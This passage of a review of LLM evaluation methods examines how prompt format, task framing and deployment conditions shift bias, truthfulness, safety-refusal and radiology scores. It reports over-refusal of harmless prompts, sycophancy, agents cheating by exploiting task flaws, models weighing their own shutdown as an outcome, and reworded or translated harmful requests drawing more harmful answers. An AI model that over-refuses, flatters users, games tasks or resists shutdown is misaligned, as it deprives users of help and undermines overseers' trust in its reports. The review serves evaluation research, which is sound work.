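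Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, repeated the exercise with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented the answer options in 11 ways, such as with letters, with bullets or not at all, and asked for either the answer or the reasoning first. This made 22 groups of prompt choices, and they ran each group five times. For every model and category of question, they calculated

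$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the 22 groups}}{\text{total variation among the 110 scores}}.$$

Even if the format made no difference, $\eta^2$ would average 21/109, or 19%, because averages of five runs differ by chance. The standard correction replaces $\eta^2$ with $1 - (1 - \eta^2) \times 109/88$. The table shows the median results after this correction for BBQ and for Difference-Awareness, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise when they should treat groups differently.

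| Score | Median $\eta^2$ | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | 55% | 44% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 61% | 52% |
| Difference-Awareness, difference score | 90% | 88% |
| Difference-Awareness, context score | 85% | 81% |

Prompt format clearly matters, though on BBQ it accounts for only about half of the variation. These percentages compare the effect of format with the randomness between runs, so they don't show how far the scores moved. Some models had very little randomness. Tang and colleagues ran the Ministral 3 models at a temperature of 0.05, so even a tiny effect of format could account for nearly all of the variation in those models' scores.

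The most dramatic result is a 57-fold range in the bias score of one model, GLM 4.7 Flash. On disambiguated questions about physical appearance, it scored 0.122 under one format and -0.002 under another, on a scale from -1 to 1. The spread of about 0.12 is more useful than the ratio, which is so large mainly because the second score is almost zero. On age, the same model's score ranged from 0.111 to 0.000, which is a slightly smaller spread but an infinite ratio.

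The sign flips need the same caution. For each category, Tang and colleagues list the scores farthest from and nearest to zero. For GLM 4.7 Flash, these have opposite signs in four of 18 cases, but the nearer score in each is within 0.005 of zero, so the model looks biased under one format and neutral under another. The unlisted scores could include larger reversals. The listed scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show no sign flips, but the size of their bias varies. Claude's score on ambiguous questions about age, for example, ranged from 0.19 to 0.39.

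In the four categories whose rankings Tang and colleagues plotted, models often moved from one end of the ranking to the other when the prompt format changed. One of these categories was ambiguous questions about sexual orientation, where nine of the 13 models always scored within 0.03 of zero, so frequent reversals were to be expected. Some of the order stayed the same on ambiguous questions about age. GPT-5.5 scored between 0.07 and 0.12 and was less biased than both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B under all 22 formats. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.33 and 0.43.

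### Replacing the test with a conversation

Tang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should observe how models treat people in conversation. In their alternative, MAC-Fairness, two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question. The prompt gives only one copy an identity, such as "You are a Black physician". When the copies disagree, the researchers record how often each switches to the other's previous answer. They then compare conversations that differ in only one aspect of identity. For example, if a copy switches after 30% of disagreements when it has no assigned race, but after 25% when the prompt describes it as Black, the assigned race has lowered its switching rate by five percentage points.

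They ran 8 million such conversations with eight open-weight models and questions from three benchmarks. Assigning an identity had a statistically significant effect on all three benchmarks in 10 of the 48 combinations of model and identity. In all 10, it made the model more stubborn. Most of these cases involved the identities "Black" and "Older", and they occurred mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. In six direct comparisons, models held their positions more firmly as Black, older or female than as white, young or male.

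The researchers then told one copy the other's identity. Only GLM 4.7 Flash showed significant differences between paired groups on all three benchmarks. It gave in more often to a copy described as Black than to one described as white, and more often to one described as female than to one described as male.

These patterns recur across benchmarks, which is encouraging, but unlike BBQ's results, which changed with the prompt format, they have been tested in only one format. Every conversation put the reasoning before the answer and showed no answer options. Comparing two conversations cancels any effect of format that is the same in both, but not an effect on how the model reacts to identity, so another format could still produce different patterns. It is also unclear what stubbornness in a debate implies for other uses, such as a hiring tool, which could treat applicants unfairly without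 arguing with anyone.

### Judging one person or choosing between two

Some bias tests present one person at a time, and others make the model choose between people. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing benchmarks into both formats in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*. A question in the first format might be "Should the school hire Mary?", while one in the second might be whether it should hire Mary or James. They measured bias by a parity gap, which for a forced choice is the share of answers favouring one side minus the share favouring the other. The gap ranges from -1 to 1.

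Models showed much more bias when they had to choose between two people. On RedditBias, a benchmark of stereotyped sentences, GPT-OSS-120B had a gender gap of 0.77 in forced choices and only 0.06 when it judged each sentence separately. Choosing between two people and assessing one are different tasks rather than two wordings of the same one, but two gender bias benchmarks may differ in this way. The gender gap nearly vanished when the text contained enough information to settle the answer.

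Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changed the ranking. On StereoSet, another stereotype benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B had the largest gender gap of the ten main models when prompted to reason step by step (0.65) and the smallest when not (0.00). A gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean the model was fair, because Marcuzzi and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, and a model that always picked option A would also have a gap of zero.

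To see whether wording mattered too, they wrote three versions each of the opening, the instructions and the closing line, and arranged them in two layouts, which made 54 variants of each prompt. They tested these on a subset of models and benchmarks. With step-by-step reasoning, the models' preferences varied less between variants, so an evaluator would need fewer prompts to estimate the bias reliably. The preferences were also usually stronger, so the smaller variation does not mean the models were less biased.

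Adding a "prefer not to answer" option can greatly change a model's BBQ score. Qwen3.6-35B had a parity gap of 0.34 on ambiguous gender questions without the option. When it could decline, it did so 95.3% of the time, so the gap across all its responses could be no more than 0.047 even if every remaining answer fitted the stereotype. On StereoSet, the same model declined only 19.6% of the time, and the other nine models declined even less often.

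On StereoSet, the answers models still give when allowed to abstain show much the same preferences as before, which supports Marcuzzi and colleagues' argument that abstention hides bias. On BBQ, however, their figures show that the gap among the remaining answers shrank by more than five points for nine of the ten models. For a product that allows abstention, both the abstention rate and the bias of the remaining answers matter. A forced-choice score alone would greatly overstate how often users see a biased answer to questions like BBQ's.

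### Prompts that reveal the test

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test of gender bias. They gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender, and whether it gave an explicit instruction or a sentence for the model to continue.

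The change is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If "he", "she" and "they" go from 60%, 20% and 20% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the result is 0.3, because 30 percentage points have moved from "he" to "they". For most models the average was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, and the shift generally went from "he" towards "they". Mentioning gender had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B, and such differences between models can change their ranking.

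When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published benchmarks, the bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed. Text that discusses gender explicitly may use "they" more often, and a model trained on it would reproduce the pattern, so Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detected the test. Some of their prompts also changed the question, for example by asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word". Even so, a low bias score from a prompt that mentions gender is weak evidence that a model will show little bias when it writes a reference letter or a story from a prompt that doesn't.

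### Truthfulness and hallucination

Truthfulness scores look steadier. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older models on multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the order of the worked examples or answer options, or paraphrasing the text. On TruthfulQA, these changes made the accuracies of the largest models from six families vary with a standard deviation of only about one point. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 39.3% and Llama 2 13B Chat 33.0%, so variation of that size would not reverse their order. The two weakest models were 0.2 points apart, so their order could easily have changed.

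Individual answers were far less stable. Between 17% and 23% of TruthfulQA questions got a different answer under at least one version of the prompt. On Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination, the range was 31% to 61%. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were almost equally accurate on Med-HALT, at 34.8% and 34.6%, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions. Rewording a question can expose guesses but not misconceptions that the model repeats every time, which are the more common kind of error on TruthfulQA.

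Reasoning instructions and worked examples can change how models rank on truthfulness tests, but part of the apparent effect comes from the order of the answer options. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found smaller changes in rank after properly shuffling TruthfulQA's answer options. In its overall ranking of seven models, which combines several benchmarks, adding worked examples to a step-by-step prompt swapped the positions of only two Qwen3 models. This changed the order of one pair out of 21, for a Kendall's tau of 0.90.

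When models write their own answers, the choice of judge can matter more. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the same set of TruthfulQA answers passed 61.1% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, 50.6% with a Qwen model and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. If each developer used a different judge, a 20-point gap between their published scores might come entirely from the judges.

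There is little evidence on how prompt wording affects open-ended hallucination. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 who wrote 1,004 academic works and found that three wordings produced similar rates of invented information. Because it tested only one model, it couldn't show whether a ranking of models would stay the same across wordings. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) studied models compressed to use less memory and found that honest or neutral instructions gave more stable and accurate answers than deceptive ones. But an instruction to deceive changes what the model is asked to do, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

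Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user asserts, is much less stable. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models chose an answer when the prompt asserted it. The increase was 42.5 points with one family of prompts, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In a small test in Twi, a language of Ghana, one paraphrase cut Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing the asserted answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. The rate rose with all three families, but only the third would have met a limit of, for example, 25 points.

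### Harmful answers and refusals

The fullest evidence on harmful content comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, and used an LLM judge to identify answers containing usable harmful content. The table shows the percentage of such answers and Kendall's tau calculated from those percentages.

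| Form of request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Tau with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 7.6 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 18.9 | |
| Paraphrase | 7.0 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese translation | 6.2 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Mixed English and Chinese | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| Indirect question | 6.2 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

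GPT-4o was the safest model for every form of request. DeepSeek-V3 went from least safe on the original requests to second safest on indirect questions. This comparison is the least reliable, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect questions and the judge found that only 82.4% of them kept the original intent. Some of the other changes reflect differences of only a few responses. With 370 paraphrased requests, GPT-4o gave one fewer harmful answer than GPT-4o mini, and the other three models were within four harmful answers of each other.

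The requests that drew harmful answers differed from one form to another. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests it handled safely in their original form produced a harmful answer in at least one other form. Zhou and colleagues tested two of the models for randomness by repeating each original prompt five times. This produced no new harmful answers, so rewording caused the new ones from those two models. If a harmful answer in any of the five forms counts as a failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rises from 14.9% to 27.8%, making it the least safe of the five models. A company worried about determined attackers might prefer this measure to an average.

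Over-refusal also varied with wording. Rewording 250 harmless prompts turned between 6% and 18% of a model's answers into refusals. These are all older models, and newer ones may be steadier.

The judge's prompt also adds uncertainty. Across the 12 versions Zhang tried, a model's measured rate of harmful responses varied by 13.4 points on average. There is much less evidence on toxic language. Marcuzzi and colleagues used a toxicity benchmark, but they asked models which group was more likely to have made a toxic statement, which measures stereotyping rather than the toxicity of the model's own language.

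A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of how often it gives harmful answers. When Zhou and colleagues translated the harmful requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell by 13 percentage points, but it gave about half as many harmful answers. Many of its extra replies evidently contained nothing usable. However, the researchers cut off responses at 256 tokens (a few paragraphs at most), which may have hidden some harmful content.

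Counting refusals can also reward a model for refusing indiscriminately. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts involving benign, borderline or potentially dangerous biological targets. It used Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on benign ones, to score how well each model distinguished between risk levels. A model that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 100% but a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

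Two models with the same refusal rate can also differ in how consistently they refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on more than 10,000 harmless prompts arranged in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B refused 499 and Qwen3 8B refused 500. The paper's "confusion rate" is meant to show what share of these refusals seriously contradict the model's acceptance of similar prompts. It was 41% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. This difference is hard to interpret because the measure rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike. A high value could therefore mean that the model accepted only looser paraphrases of the prompts it refused, which would make its refusals less contradictory.

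How much wording affects refusals also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models rating offensive text refused more often when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under the least insistent prompts. On a task that asked whether one sentence followed from another, the prompt made almost no difference.

Refusal rankings can be stable when the gaps between models are large. In Weidener and colleagues' main test, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. When they tried four other system prompts on five models, using 36 of the test prompts, the order of the providers stayed the same. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Four providers form only six pairs whose order could change, so this is modest evidence that the ranking is stable. It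 is stronger evidence that a refusal rate measured under one system prompt may not hold under another.

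## How the task a model is given changes its behaviour

Outside benchmarks, users raise the same question through different tasks. One user asks which of two countries is more democratic, while another asks for a news article or video script that has to take a side. The deployment condition, meaning the technical setting in which a model answers, also varies. A hospital might give its model a search tool, a set of guidelines or neither, and this choice affects which errors the model makes.

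### One question inside five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-30B. The study used five framings. In the neutral framing, the prompt contained only the question. In the other four, the prompt began with a statement that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and ended with an instruction to reason within that task before choosing. The models could write several hundred words before answering.

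In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. Each model received all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in each order, for every trait and framing.

The framing of the task significantly changed the models' choices in 111 of 300 comparisons (37%), whereas chance alone would produce about 15 at the study's significance level. Each comparison tested one model on one trait under two of the five framings, and the study covered five models and six traits. Claude was the most sensitive to framing, with significant changes in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Framing significantly changed choices in 40% of comparisons on matters of taste and 31% of those on democracy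 and life expectancy. Claude accounted for 14 of the 31 significant results in the second group.

Kerche, Zook and Graham had reported that ChatGPT favours the richer countries of the Global North. To see how far the rankings moved, Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias by subtracting the average rank of the seven Northern countries from that of the eight Southern ones. The result is 7.5 if every Northern country ranks above every Southern one, and zero if neither group is favoured. Between framings, this gap changed by an average of 1.9 places on matters of taste and 0.4 on the two measurable traits.

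All five models were more favourable to the South when writing a vlog, and more favourable to the North in the neutral framing, which asks only the bare question, than they were on average. An audit that uses only the bare question will therefore measure each model near the pro-North end of its range. The bare question is also a framing, and in this case an unrepresentative one, although such audits usually use it because it looks free of context.

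### Framing compared with paraphrasing

The researchers repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded framings, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. Rewording significantly changed the choices in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), while changing the framing did so in 22 of 60 (37%). Changing the temperature had a significant effect in 8 of 150 comparisons (5%), which is what chance would produce.

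The North-South gap on matters of taste gives a better idea of the sizes involved:

| Framing | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Rewording moved the gap by an average of 0.15 places. Switching between two framings in the original wording moved it by an average of 0.88 places, about six times as much. Most of the effect of switching comes from the vlog framing. Among the other four framings, the average difference is 0.30 places, twice the effect of rewording.

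The rewording also replaced only a few words and left the layout alone, whereas Romanou and colleagues found that padding a prompt with blank lines could change the ranking of models more than typos did. The experiment supports the claim that a change of task can matter more than a light paraphrase, but it doesn't show that task always matters more than format, and the comparison used only one model.

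The 37% figure depends on how the prompts are worded and whether the model reasons before answering. With the reworded prompts, 31 of Llama's 60 comparisons between framings were significant instead of 22. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the number rose to 41, even though the difference between the neutral and vlog gaps fell from 2.0 places to 1.0. Without reasoning, the model more often made the same choice when the two countries swapped positions (88%, up from 82%), and more consistent choices make small differences easier to detect. A count of significant results therefore partly measures how consistent a model is, which could also explain some of the difference between Claude and the small Llama model.

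### Exchange rates between outcomes

The second experiment tested a stronger claim by Mazeika and colleagues, that large models have coherent value systems from which it is possible to work out how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. Trhlik and colleagues had each model compare every pair of 50 outcomes under every framing. The outcomes included a nuclear war, receiving a million dollars, preventing a death in Europe, saving 100 elephants and stopping the model's own shutdown.

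They then fitted a Thurstone model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a scale. Each outcome $A$ gets a utility $\mu_A$ and a noise level $\sigma_A$, and the probability that the model prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are equal, the probability is a half, and it approaches 1 as $A$ pulls ahead. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every framing. The exchange rate between two outcomes is then $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$.

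Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 3 in both the neutral and Reddit framings, while saving 100 elephants has a utility of 1.5 in the neutral framing and 0.6 in the Reddit framing. Preventing one death is then worth two of these elephant rescues in the neutral framing and five in the Reddit framing, a 2.5-fold change in the exchange rate.

For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest of the five exchange rates by the smallest. The median ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude and averaged 2.47 across the five models. The dollar value the models placed on a human life varied by a median factor of 1.89.

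The range across all five framings exaggerates the effect of switching from one framing to another, which was typically a 1.55-fold shift. Ratios also become very large when a utility is close to zero, as with the 57-fold range in GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score. For Mistral Small 4, 5% of the pairs shifted by more than 155-fold, probably more because of this arithmetic than because of any change in values.

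Letting the model reason within the task seems to increase the movement a lot. Qwen3-30B's median ratio was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without. The experiment didn't test rewording, so part of the 2.47 might also appear if only the prompt's wording changed.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between framings. Nuclear war, for example, was unattractive in every framing. Still, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings, and some of these changes concern what safety evaluators look for. In some framings, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region. It did so for six of seven regions when writing a school essay and for two in a vlog, but for none in the other three framings, so an evaluator who asked only the bare question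 would have missed it.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences really changed. A model writing a vlog speaks in the first person for the user, and it may be choosing what it expects a vlogger to say. The cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to say what a model values in general, but hardly at all to a company that sells a script-writing tool, because its customers see the scripts either way.

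These are also models' rankings of countries and outcomes, so they don't show that an evaluator's ranking of the models would change. If a vlog moved every model's North-South gap by two places, the same model could still be the least biased.

One smaller experiment did rank models. Nine models wrote essays, posts and scripts on 100 topics, and software scored the texts for emotions such as joy and fear and for personality traits such as openness. The researchers measured agreement between the five rankings, one for each framing, with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.66, which for five rankings corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of $(5 \times 0.66 - 1)/4$, or 0.58. The order therefore changed with the task, but the models were nearly tied, since the texts typically differed from a reference text by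 only 0.3 percentage points on these scores, and emotional tone is also a weak measure of trust.

### The same forecast in six settings

The answer to a subjective question, such as which country has better vibes, may reasonably depend on who is asking, but a 15% probability should mean the same thing in any context. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models describe the same kinds of numerical forecast in the same way when the subject changes. They generated 100 sets of probabilities, ranging from very low to very high and from tightly bunched to spread out. They told nine models that the numbers concerned floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a bet, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights.

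The models had to pick one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty. The calibration score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving some phrases unused.

The setting changed the calibration of most models, but in no consistent direction. Calibration was not reliably better or worse when the stakes were high, or when the forecast concerned one person rather than a whole population. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. It averaged 0.96 on likelihood, well ahead of Qwen3-32B in second place at 0.78, so a change of setting would probably not move it out of first place. All nine models did poorly on uncertainty, with none scoring above 0.40.

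Scores varied less between settings when the prompt gave the most likely value and the strength of the evidence than when the model had to work them out from 100 numbers. Some of the differences between settings may have come from the model's assigned role, since the cancer prompt cast it as a doctor and the betting prompt cast it as a gambler. Still, GPT-5.4's steady scores show that an irrelevant setting need not affect a model's answers, at least when it chooses from a list of phrases.

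### Giving a model documents

Deployment conditions change what a model can use to answer the same question. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in radiology with an approach they call SaFE-Scale. They gave 34 open-weight models the 200 multiple-choice questions in their RadSaFE-200 set under six conditions.

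- **Closed-book:** the model saw only the question and the options.
- **Clean evidence:** it also saw a short explanation written by a radiologist.
- **Conflict evidence:** this was the same explanation with one distracting sentence added.
- **Standard retrieval:** it saw passages from a single search of Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site.
- **Agentic retrieval:** a separate system broke the question into parts, searched Radiopaedia for evidence on each option and wrote a report for the model.
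- **Maximum context:** retrieved passages filled as much of the model's input as would fit.

A radiologist labelled every option before the tests. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if someone acted on it. A dangerously overconfident answer is wrong, clinically risky and very stable when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers measured stability by how concentrated the repeated answers were, with a cut-off of 0.80. For a question with four options asked 20 times, at least 19 answers must agree to reach that cut-off.

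These are the averages over the 34 models, in percent:

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Maximum context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

No hospital could deploy clean evidence, despite the large improvement it appears to offer, because the radiologist wrote each explanation knowing the correct answer. For a question about treatment after a stent is placed in a leg artery, the correct option was that patients should routinely receive two antiplatelet drugs, and the evidence stated that guidelines recommend two antiplatelet drugs, so answering took little more than reading. A real search tool has to find the right passage without knowing the answer.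 Wind and colleagues therefore describe 94.1% as an upper bound on what better documents could achieve for these models. Conflict evidence has the same advantage, because it contains the clean explanation.

On average, safety and accuracy mostly rose and fell together, although the paper's title suggests that they diverge. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of all errors in every condition, so conditions with fewer errors generally had fewer dangerous ones too.

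Agentic retrieval is the exception. It was 2.1 points more accurate than standard retrieval, but high-risk errors rose from 9.6% to 10.3% and dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. The agentic system wrote one report per question and gave it to every model, so a misleading report could mislead them all. Results for individual questions suggest that this explains the increases. On one question about the chest, 18% of the models made a high-risk error with standard retrieval and 100% did with the agentic report. On a neuroradiology question, the share rose from 12% to 91%. On other questions the report helped greatly, cutting high-risk errors from 53% to zero in one case.

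With 200 questions, those two failures add 0.8 points to the average high-risk rate, more than the whole increase of 0.7. If the system had written two better reports, agentic retrieval would have looked no more dangerous than standard retrieval by this measure. Testing 34 models does not solve this problem, because models that read the same bad report are not independent tests of the retrieval system. The rise in overconfidence is larger and fits the same explanation, since a tidy report that supports the wrong option will make a model choose it repeatedly.

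Two other safety measures improved. Answers that directly supported an unsafe recommendation fell from 1.9% to 1.6%, and answers that contradicted the clean evidence fell from 11.7% to 9.0%. The drop in contradictions deserves little weight, because the first radiologist to label the options marked 40% of them as contradictions and a second marked only 4%. One also marked 33% of the options as high-risk and the other 69%, so the absolute rates in the table depend heavily on who labelled the options.

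### How much the condition matters and how much the model

Wind and colleagues conclude that the deployment condition matters more than the model family. They base this on an analysis of variance, which splits up the differences among the 204 scores that 34 models produce in six conditions. The score $z_{mc}$ of model $m$ in condition $c$ is written as

$$z_{mc} = \mu + \text{family}_m + \text{condition}_c + (\text{family} \times \text{condition})_{mc} + \text{remainder}_{mc}.$$

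Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The family term is how far a family, such as Qwen, averages above or below $\mu$, and the condition term is the same difference for a condition, such as standard retrieval. The third term measures how unusually well or badly a family does in a particular condition. Squaring each term and summing over all the scores gives its share of the total variation.

| Score | Condition | Family | Family in a given condition | Remainder |
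|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43% | 9% | 6% | 42% |
| High-risk errors | 45% | 8% | 4% | 43% |
| Dangerous overconfidence | 38% | 17% | 8% | 37% |

In the first row, the condition accounts for about five times as much variation as the model family, but family captures only part of the difference between models. The Qwen family here runs from half a billion to 235 billion parameters, and the differences between its large and small members are counted in the remainder. All the variation in accuracy outside the condition column, 57% of the total, is variation among models under the same condition.

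The condition's share also depends on which conditions the researchers chose to include, and two of the six all but gave the answer away. The published averages allow a rough calculation of what happens without them. The variance of the six average accuracies is 73.6. If that is 43% of the total, the total is about 171, which leaves about 98 for differences among models in the same condition. Without clean and conflict evidence, the four remaining averages lie between 73.5% and 78.1%, and their variance is only 3.3. The condition's share is then about

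$$\frac{3.3}{3.3 + 98} \approx 3\%.$$

The true share is probably even lower, because the models differed more from each other in these four conditions than in the two with written evidence. The same calculation gives about 5% for high-risk errors and 10% for dangerous overconfidence.

Among the conditions a hospital could choose from, the choice of model accounted for far more of the variation than the choice of condition. This result depends partly on which models were tested. The panel includes some tiny models that no hospital would consider, and they make the models look more different than a realistic shortlist would. The study does show that clean evidence nearly closes the gap between models, with all seven families averaging between 90.4% and 97.0%.

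### Whether the models changed places

The variance shares don't show whether the order of the models changed. Wind and colleagues list separate results for nine of the models, which they had picked for another experiment on combining models. These are the results without documents and with standard retrieval, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, closed-book | Accuracy, retrieval | High-risk, closed-book | High-risk, retrieval |
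|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.9 | 86.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.4 | 84.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.9 | 87.4 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.9 | 84.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9 | 85.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 | 74.3 | 13.5 | 9.0 |

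Giving the models documents changed which one ranked first on both accuracy and high-risk errors. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model without documents, and Mistral Large 3 was with them. Gemma 4 made the fewest high-risk errors without documents but fell to sixth with them, while Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B tied for first.

Retrieval slightly lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models and raised that of the next four by 2.6 to 5.6 points. The retrieved passages may have mostly supplied facts that the strongest models already knew, along with some distracting material. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model that scores best without documents will still be the best once it adds a search tool.

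The safety ranking, based on high-risk errors, was much less stable across conditions than the accuracy ranking. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models, five reversed on accuracy and two were tied in at least one condition, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.67. On high-risk errors, 11 pairs reversed and three were tied, giving a tau of 0.31.

Much of that instability could be noise. With retrieval, the six models with the fewest high-risk errors made them on 10 to 13 of 200 questions (5.0% to 6.5%). The standard error of such a rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so the order of these six models means very little. The larger changes are more likely to be real. Llama 3.3 70B went from 18 high-risk errors to 10, and Gemma 4 went from 10 to 13. The three least accurate models were the same in both conditions.

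With conflict evidence, Gemma 4 dropped from second place on accuracy to a tie for seventh, but all nine models were within 3.5 points of each other. When accuracy differs so little, a buyer would do better to compare price or speed.

### Agents that act in different scenarios

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, can go wrong in more ways than a model that picks an option. For example, it can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment instead of doing the work. How often an agent cheats depends on the scenario as well as the model, because some tasks offer more opportunities to cheat, such as a coding test that leaves its answer file readable.

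*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. That doesn't show whether the same models cheat most in every scenario, which a company choosing an agent for one kind of work needs to know.

An average over scenarios can favour the wrong model for a particular use. Suppose model A cheats in 2% of coding tasks and 30% of data-analysis tasks, while model B cheats in 10% and 12%. B has the lower average, 11% against 16%, but a company that needs a model only for coding should prefer A.

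An evaluator needs enough runs in each scenario to find such reversals. With 40 runs, the estimate of a true 10% cheating rate has a standard error of 4.7 points, and an agent that cheats 2% of the time will show no cheating in almost half of such tests. With 400 runs, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the chance of seeing no cheating from an agent with a 2% rate falls to about 0.03%.

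## What counts as a failure in medicine and in creative writing

Suppose a model writes: "Ruth Adler, 58, started taking Quellarin in March. Within a week her heartbeat was regular, and she stopped her blood thinner." Quellarin doesn't exist. This passage would be ordinary in a short story, but in a summary of a real patient's record it could lead a doctor to withhold the blood thinner that protects her from a stroke.

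For the summary, assume that the record gives Ruth's age as 58, shows that she still takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, and doesn't mention Quellarin or a recovery. For the story, assume that she is a fictional character. The words are identical, but an evaluator who scores them on four trust metrics gets different results:

| Score | Short story | Clinical summary |
|---|---|---|
| Factual support | No source to check against | 1 claim in 4 supported |
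| Severity of error | No error to grade | High |
| Over-refusal | None | None |
| Disclosure of personal details | None, because Ruth is fictional | Fine for her cardiologist, not for her employer |

Factual support is the share of claims that a trusted source confirms. The record confirms Ruth's age but not the new drug, the recovery or the end of the blood thinner, so the summary scores 25%. A program could also check the story's claims, find no support and report 0%, but the author couldn't use that number to judge the story. Severity is also meaningless for the story, because it measures what happens when someone acts on an error, and nobody will treat a patient based on the story.

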